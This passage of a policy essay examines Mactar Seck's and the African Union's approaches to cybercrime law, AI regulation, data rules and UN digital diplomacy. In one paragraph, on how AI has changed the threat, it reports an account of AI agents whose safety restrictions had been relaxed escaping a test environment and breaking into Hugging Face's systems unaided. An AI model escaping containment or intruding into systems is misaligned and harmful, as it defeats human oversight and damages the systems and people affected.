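At the 2024 forum, Seck proposed building skills, putting regulation in place and working across borders as remedies. ECA had begun work on all three in March 2022, when it organised a cybersecurity summit with the government of Togo. Governments at the summit adopted the Lomé Declaration, promising to develop national strategies, train specialists, set up regulators and support regional bodies through which countries could help each other. ITWeb counts 28 participating countries, while Kamau, a journalist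 in Nairobi, counts 29. The declaration is a political promise that nobody can enforce in court.

It was also supposed to lead to an African cybersecurity centre in Lomé, which Seck mentioned in *Global Africa* as one of ECA's responses to cybercrime. UNECA's *Lomé Declaration* says the centre will provide independent expertise and help with cross-border investigations. The declaration dates the agreement with Togo to 16 August 2022, but the study Seck coordinated gives 29 July. In December 2024, Seck was still talking about "establishing" the centre, and ECA describes what the centre will do but not any case it has handled.

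The third measure was a guideline for a model law, which ECA launched in November 2022. A model law is a text that parliaments can adapt, and it is useful because cybercriminals rarely operate in only one country. Suppose a man in one country empties bank accounts in another. If this isn't a crime in his own country, its courts may refuse to extradite him. A judge may also reject the records that prove his guilt if the two countries have different rules on electronic evidence. INTERPOL reports that criminal networks exploit differences in national laws by moving their operations. Seck said the guideline would help set shared protocols. But it isn't binding, and in UNECA's *Experts brainstorm on a cybersecurity model law for Africa* (2022), Jean-Paul Adam, then Seck's director, warned that a badly drafted model law could leave countries with laws full of "gaping holes".

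The AU already had a binding text, the Malabo Convention, which it adopted in June 2014 to cover electronic transactions, personal data protection and cybersecurity, including cybercrime. The convention needed ratification by 15 of the AU's 55 members to take effect and reached that number only in 2023. The Lomé Declaration called for more ratifications, and ECA was still urging governments to ratify "without delay" in its January 2025 study. According to INTERPOL, several countries have passed laws in line with the convention but apply them unevenly. The convention is also older than today's AI systems. A revision could deal with AI-generated fraud, but states took nine years to bring the first version into force and might be just as slow to accept a second.

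### Cybercrime laws and free expression

A cybercrime law can also be used to silence critics. If it bans "false information" online without defining it, a prosecutor can charge a journalist for reporting on corruption that has not yet been proved in court. Powers that let police trace a fraudster's messages can also let them trace a journalist's sources. In the news article that INTERPOL cites for Serianu's estimate, Bulanda Nkhowani of the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative accuses authorities in several African countries, including Cameroon, Ethiopia and Uganda, of repeatedly shutting down the internet. She says many governments violate digital rights to gain or keep undemocratic power.

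Seck spoke at a session on this problem in Dar es Salaam in May 2025. The Internet Governance Forum's *Parliamentarians Empowering Africa's Digital Future* (2025) lists him as a speaker but attributes no remarks to him, so his position is unknown. The programme included a warning that rules on content, surveillance and platforms could seriously endanger free expression. Yet the session's six suggestions were mostly about harmonising laws, training experts, regulating companies and introducing digital identity. None included a specific safeguard for speech, such as a narrow definition of offences or a requirement that police get a judge's permission before reading messages.

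### How AI has changed the threat

AI has made Seck's warning more urgent since he gave the interview. In *When the attacker is a machine*, a blog post ECA published in October 2026, Russ, Cyra and Dembele argue that a sophisticated attack used to require expertise, patience and often the support of a state or criminal organisation, but that AI now helps people with modest skills find weaknesses and write attack code. Their main example is a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testers had relaxed the safety restrictions on OpenAI models, and AI agents using those models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems with no human directing them.

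Most African victims face criminals who use AI to write convincing phishing messages, imitate voices and faces, and invent identities that can pass a bank's checks. CADE's *Africa faces rising AI-enabled cybercrime as calls grow for rights-based local solutions* (2026) reports INTERPOL's finding that 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa is AI-enabled. That share is uncertain, because police often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a message. INTERPOL also found that reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, while the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. Better reporting may explain some of the increase.

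AI can help defenders too, for example by finding flaws before criminals do. But staff still have to install the fixes, which may take an understaffed ministry weeks. This strengthens Seck's case for training, but it doesn't support his figure, since the $5 billion in direct damage would have to grow about seventyfold to reach 10% of GDP.

### The farewell lecture and the risks Seck left out

Seck's last known statement on these dangers is his farewell lecture of May 2026. According to ECA, he reviewed two decades of progress in connectivity, policy, innovation and regional cooperation, and ECA's part in it, then discussed "seven major risks" and the gap between policy and delivery. He also set out the commitments he thought necessary and the areas where ECA could lead over the next ten years. ECA describes the coming decade as an "existential crossroads" that will decide whether Africa leads,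 adapts or falls behind, but doesn't make clear whether the phrase is Seck's.

ECA's account doesn't list the seven risks. Neither does the agenda, which is the only document on UNECA's *Farewell Lecture of Mactar Seck*, the French version of the event page. Without slides or a transcript, the list can't be recovered from the written record. Cybercrime and foreign dependence are obvious candidates, but guessing the rest could attribute to Seck views he never expressed.

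*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), covers a broader range of AI risks than Seck did in his earlier remarks, and sorts them into malicious use, malfunction and effects on society as a whole. Like Seck, these researchers and practitioners are concerned about dependence on foreign technology, and they point to Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in African data centres. They also worry about scarce computing power, which is close to his concern about infrastructure.

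Seck says little about election interference in his recorded remarks. Segun and colleagues cite an OpenAI report about accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. OpenAI banned the accounts. The example is evidence of an attempt, not of any effect on the result. Their evidence from Kenya is weaker. They say that AI-altered audio spread false stories during the 2022 election, but the BBC article they cite is about misinformation over academic qualifications. The danger is still real, and Seck's remedies would do little to reduce it, because someone can post a fake recording of a candidate without breaking into any network.

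Seck talks about the jobs that data could create, while Segun and colleagues warn of large-scale job disruption. Both could be right, since a new data centre may hire a few dozen engineers while AI replaces hundreds of call-centre workers in the same city. They also say that Africa will bear a disproportionate share of AI's environmental costs. Seck treats electricity mainly as something Africa needs more of, although the solar and wind power he recommends would reduce the pollution from producing it.

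Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Some countries have teams that respond to computer attacks, but none has an institute for AI safety. A response team can tell a health ministry that someone has broken into its servers, but finding out that a chatbot is giving dangerous medical advice in Hausa takes a different kind of test. The paper proposes creating an AI safety institute for the continent, along with an early warning system that would test AI in more than 25 African languages.

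## Rules, ethics and the African Union's AI strategy

Suppose a start-up in Dakar has built software that detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays and wants to sell it to clinics in three other African countries. Under an *ethical principle* such as fairness, the software should work as well for women as for men, but nobody can fine the company if it doesn't. *Binding regulation* could make the company prove this in a test and let a health regulator withdraw the software if it failed. *Harmonisation* would let the company take one test that all four countries accept. Governments can harmonise strict laws, lenient laws or mere principles, so a call for common rules doesn't determine how strict they should be.

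Seck wants fairly light common rules, with governments acting "as facilitators" for business. In *Global Africa*, he relayed ECA's warning against "overly strict regulations" but didn't name a law that was too strict or explain how to recognise one. He doesn't oppose all regulation, since he also says ECA helps states develop the rules they need to protect themselves.

His clearest example of a facilitating government concerns tax. At the AU's session at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, he complained that governments generally look to the digital sector for tax revenue. He argued that if they adjusted those taxes, total revenue would rise, because digital technology also helps health, education and finance. That may be true, but a finance minister who cuts a tax loses revenue this year in return for later growth that ECA's model predicts.

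Facilitation is less adequate for the X-ray software. If it misses a woman's tuberculosis, she and the clinic may not find out for months, so competition between companies won't quickly drive out a bad product. Someone has to test the software and have the power to stop its sale. A good test could also help the start-up, because a hospital that can't tell which software is sound may not buy any.

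### One start-up, several data rules

The start-up also needs X-rays from its new customers to improve the software. One country lets X-rays leave if the patient agrees. A second requires the data regulator to approve the destination first, and the third makes hospitals keep all X-rays on servers inside its borders. The company could cope with any one of these rules, but to satisfy all three it needs consent forms, an approval that may take a year, and a rented server with someone to run it. Even then, it can't combine all the X-rays in Dakar. It could train a copy of the model in the third country and bring back only the trained model, but that takes engineers a small company may not have.

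A large American company could pay for all of this. Each government may have written its rule to gain control over data, but together the rules favour the foreign companies that Seck wants Africa to depend on less. This is the best argument for the common rules he wants. At the AU session he put fragmented policy first among the continent's digital problems, and said the aim was a single digital market to support the free trade area.

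Common rules wouldn't necessarily help, though. If all four countries let data go anywhere, the start-up and the American company both save money, but the governments lose much of their control. If all four require storage at home, the start-up still needs four servers, even though the laws are identical. Seck's two demands fit together best if the countries treat themselves as one area, in which X-rays move freely but can leave only on shared conditions. Kampala Post's *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty* reports that the eight states of the East African Community made a similar pledge in 2026, to train AI systems on East African data, store them on regional infrastructure and have local institutions govern them.

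Such an area has drawbacks that Seck doesn't mention. The third country's health ministry would have to trust Senegal's regulator and courts with its patients' records, so the country would gain authority over foreign companies only by giving some up to its neighbours. The four governments would also have to enforce their conditions against companies whose investment they want. Those companies could call the conditions "overly strict", Seck's own phrase, though it is unclear from the interview whether he meant rules on data as well as rules on products.

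### What the Continental AI Strategy contains

The African Union's Executive Council, made up mainly of foreign ministers, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) at its session in Accra on 18–19 July 2024. The strategy has five focus areas: using AI for development, dealing with its risks, building the capacity to produce it, cooperating within Africa and beyond, and attracting investment. It sets out fifteen areas of action under these, from help for start-ups to African participation in global AI governance.

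The African Union's strategy lists more risks than Seck does, including bias, discrimination against women and vulnerable people, job losses, damage to indigenous knowledge, and doubt about who is liable when AI takes over a human task. Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, adds the risks of disinformation, surveillance, and breaches of privacy and copyright. The strategy attributes bias partly to data that usually comes from developed countries.

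The ethical principles cover human rights and dignity, diversity and African values, the protection of children, and responsible, unbiased use that respects intellectual property. The African values include Ubuntu, which the strategy explains as respect for the community over individuality. These principles can conflict. Ubuntu might justify pooling X-rays so that everyone gets better diagnoses, while a patient's right to privacy might require her consent. The list doesn't rank the principles, so a national parliament would have to decide which takes priority.

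The African Union's *Stratégie Continentale sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2024) has a separate area of action for technical standards on safety and security, which engineers can test for more easily than dignity. Its diagram labels this area "safety and equality", but the French text has "safety and security", which may confuse Francophone officials.

The strategy is a policy, not a treaty, and creates no legal duty for the start-up or for any government. In the foreword, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure urges countries to speed up its "domestication", which means adopting it into national policy and law. The AU asks its members to write national AI strategies and develop "innovative and agile" rules for advanced systems. It asks its Commission for a five-year implementation plan, African-led research on AI's risks, and an annual conference on AI safety and security. The strategy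 is meant to run from 2025 to 2030, but it sets no deadlines for these requests.

The strategy's acknowledgements thank Seck and Dereje Ashenafi, both listed for ECA, among more than 40 people who made "substantive contributions and inputs". They do not show that Seck wrote or proposed any particular passage. Souhila Amazouz of the Commission coordinated the AU's technical team, and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, gave technical support. ECA's *Africa Artificial Intelligence Innovations* presents the strategy as a collaboration with the Commission and describes it as a strategy for generative AI, though the text the AU adopted is broader.

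### Where Seck and the strategy agree

Seck and the AU agree most closely on skills. Both want to train young Africans in AI, and the AU also wants to keep trained people in Africa and retrain workers whose jobs are at risk. Seck mentions neither problem in *Global Africa*. If the Dakar start-up trains an engineer who then leaves for Paris, Seck's policy has produced talent, but Africa has not kept the benefit.

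Seck and the African Union both want local data centres. The AU also asks for diverse, high-quality datasets, available in open formats or through regulatory sandboxes, where companies can experiment under a regulator's supervision. Open data would help local start-ups, but foreign competitors could use it too. Seck talks more about managing data so that Africans gain the value and jobs it creates.

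He also worked on data policy in individual countries. In *Allocution de M. Mactar Seck*, he told a workshop on Burundi's data governance strategy that ECA saw the event as a key step for the country. He greeted representatives of the European Union, Germany's development agency GIZ and the AU's development agency. Foreign help can bring expertise that a small ministry lacks, but it also gives foreign governments a chance to shape the rules. Okolo, Abiero and Musoni examine the influence of the EU, the US and China on such rules in *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*. Seck doesn't discuss this source of dependence in the journal interview.

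The AU's wish for "agile" regulation is compatible with Seck's warning about strict rules. But the AU gives much more attention to how AI might harm people, whereas Seck's warning is about how regulation might harm products. Seck stresses private investment, while the AU also asks governments to invest their own money. Private investors may well finance a data centre in Nairobi, where companies will pay to use it, but they are less likely to finance tuberculosis screening in villages whose clinics can't pay.

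Seck's programme is closer to an older AU document, the Digital Transformation Strategy for 2020–2030, which the AI strategy builds on. The older strategy aims to create a single digital market by 2030 and covers infrastructure, skills, digital identity and cybersecurity, with AI as one of several emerging technologies. It also sets measurable targets, including a connection of at least six megabits per second for everyone, on a device costing no more than $100. With 38% of Africans online in 2024, Africa will almost certainly miss that target.

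### From the Global Digital Compact to Geneva

In December 2024 Seck also introduced a discussion at the UN's Internet Governance Forum on what African governments should do after the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact, its agreement on digital cooperation, that September. He chaired another session on the compact in June 2025. According to captions from the Internet Governance Forum, he listed the compact's five objectives as connectivity, inclusion, data governance, cybersecurity and AI. Where he said "cybersecurity", the compact calls more broadly for an open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights. A government could therefore meet the objective as Seck worded it by protecting its networks, even if it jailed its online critics.

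The Cotonou Declaration of May 2025 gave African governments a common position for WSIS+20, the twenty-year WSIS review. The UN General Assembly adopted the review's outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025. Kamau reports in *U.N. General Assembly Adopts WSIS+20; ICANN Highlights the Role of Collaboration* that the outcome extended the WSIS process to 2035 and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. Seck called this "a historic milestone" and said the document "now fully incorporates African priorities".

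That reading is generous, because the priorities Kamau lists (digital inclusion, governance that serves development, and meaningful participation by developing countries) are so broad that other governments had little reason to resist them. Her list doesn't include the annual index of digital performance proposed in Cotonou, which would have let people check whether anything had changed. The forum's permanent mandate is a more definite gain because African delegates no longer have to campaign for its renewal.

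Seck's last major role in this diplomacy was at the Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa, part of a science and technology forum that ECA's *Draft programme of work* (2026) scheduled for 26 and 27 April in Addis Ababa. He moderated the dialogue with Federica Falomi of the UN Technology Bank and spoke at the close, according to ECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa*. ECA wanted the meeting to discuss human rights, digital sovereignty, human oversight of AI, open models and compatible policies. It also wanted to send "concrete policy messages" to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva that July. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who would chair the Geneva meeting, joined online, so Africans could put their case to them directly.

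The meeting produced an Addis Ababa Declaration on AI governance, which Mandry Ntshani of South Africa's science department was scheduled to present. ECA attaches the declaration to its account of the meeting but doesn't summarise its commitments. The aims above were ECA's plans for the discussion and may differ from the declaration's terms. Delegates to another forum adopted a separate Addis Ababa Declaration, on sustainable development, in the same city on 30 April, according to ECA's *African stakeholders adopt Addis Ababa Declaration calling for transformative action on SDGs* (2026).

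The Global Dialogue grew out of a complaint Seck would recognise, that international work on AI governance had left out countries of the global South. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) reports that a UN advisory body reached this conclusion and recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's findings. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance on 6–7 July at more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries. More than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

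The chairs' summary included some of what Africans wanted. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the chairs saw growing agreement on building "capacity, not access alone", and on the gaps in computing power, data and skills that determine which countries can develop AI. Seck similarly wants Africa to produce technology as well as consume it. But many developing countries outside Africa have the same interest, and CADE's account of the summary doesn't mention the Addis Ababa Declaration, so it is unclear how much difference the April meeting made. African governments can try again at the second dialogue, scheduled for 3–4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

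### Too many plans

At a June 2025 session, Seck, who was chairing, asked Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's minister for communications and technology, how to avoid duplication. She said that international organisations were duplicating one another's work. She had raised this earlier that day with a man she thought was from Smart Africa, and he had admitted that there was some duplication. She wanted the UN to bring the organisations together, end the overlap and spend the savings on projects such as connectivity. By the end of the session, the participants had agreed on four new joint projects, including an information portal and a regional platform against misinformation.

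AI policy has the same problem. In April 2025, nine months after the AU adopted its strategy, delegates at a summit signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. It would create an Africa AI Council for oversight, according to CADE's *The Africa Declaration on AI*. An ECA report lists three major declarations and outcome documents on internet governance, AI and digital transformation from other African meetings in 2025. The East African declaration and the one from Addis Ababa followed in 2026. *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Niyel announced a common framework for six more countries in July 2026.

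A member of the audience at the AU session pointed out that if each organisation advises governments from its own framework, neighbouring countries may end up with incompatible policies. The organisations' efforts to remove differences between countries would then create new ones for the Dakar start-up.

The signatories of the Africa Declaration promised to align national policies with the AU strategy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*, so the declaration could reinforce the older strategy. Seck also sees regional blocs as a step toward continental rules. Eight East African states can probably agree on data transfers sooner than 55 AU members can. But if the blocs settle on different rules first, a continental agreement may become harder, because companies and regulators will be used to their own bloc's rules.

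Kwaku Entry (as the captions spell his name), a participant from Ghana's African Community Internet Program, raised a different objection. He told the June 2025 session that change in Africa would come from the grassroots and that policy made from the top down would be "very problematic". The acknowledgements in the AU strategy partly support his view, since most of the contributors with a listed affiliation came from the AU, regional blocs or other official bodies. ECA did invite academics, business people and a founder of a coding group for girls to the 2026 dialogue. It also runs an online platform showing 2,400 African AI innovations, which may help inventors find customers but gives them no say over the rules.

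### Money and delivery

Lacina Kone, the head of Smart Africa, said in June 2025 that more than 19 African countries, about a third of the continent, had national AI policies. According to the AU strategy, 67 countries worldwide had developed AI strategies by 2023. iAfrica (2026) reports that 52 of Africa's 54 countries signed the Africa Declaration. None of these figures is a count of AI laws, and a country can be included in both African totals without requiring anything of a company that sells faulty medical software.

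The promised sums also far exceed the funding. The Africa Declaration includes a $60 billion fund for infrastructure and start-ups. At the AU session, GIZ's director for the African Union asked how Africa would pay for its plans now that foreign aid budgets were shrinking. Participants discussed a levy of 0.02% of GDP, according to the session's summary. Africa's GDP is about $3.6 trillion, so the levy would raise about $720 million a year if every country paid, and would take more than 80 years to raise $60 billion.

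Smaller sums could still be useful. iAfrica describes a proposal by France's development finance agency and the Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan policy organisation, for a $200 million fund to build Africa's capacity to govern AI. Divided equally among 54 countries, that is about $3.7 million each, which could pay a small team to test medical software for several years, though it wouldn't build a data centre. Private investors are unlikely to pay for such a team, which is a weakness in any plan that relies mainly on them.

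Africa Science News' *Africa Urged to Shift from Resource Extraction to Innovation-Led Growth* reports that leaders at the April 2026 science forum saw Africa's problem as carrying out strategies, not writing them. Seck named the same gap between policy and delivery in his farewell lecture. Henriette Esterhuysen, who organises a school on internet governance, had told the AU session that every African forum produced excellent recommendations, but "we don't go back to them" to see whether anyone had acted. According to the session's summary, Seck pointed out that the forum is only a place for discussion and nobody has to carry out its recommendations.

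Participants suggested sending the forum's declarations to a committee of AU ministers, who could adopt them as resolutions. This would give the declarations more political weight, but ministries could ignore a resolution as easily as a declaration. Moorosi made the more demanding proposal that leaders commit to targets and governments return to the forum to report which ones they had met and missed. In his reply, Seck endorsed the idea of an accountability framework. A useful target for the start-up would be the number of countries that accept one another's data approvals and software tests, with a date for each to join.
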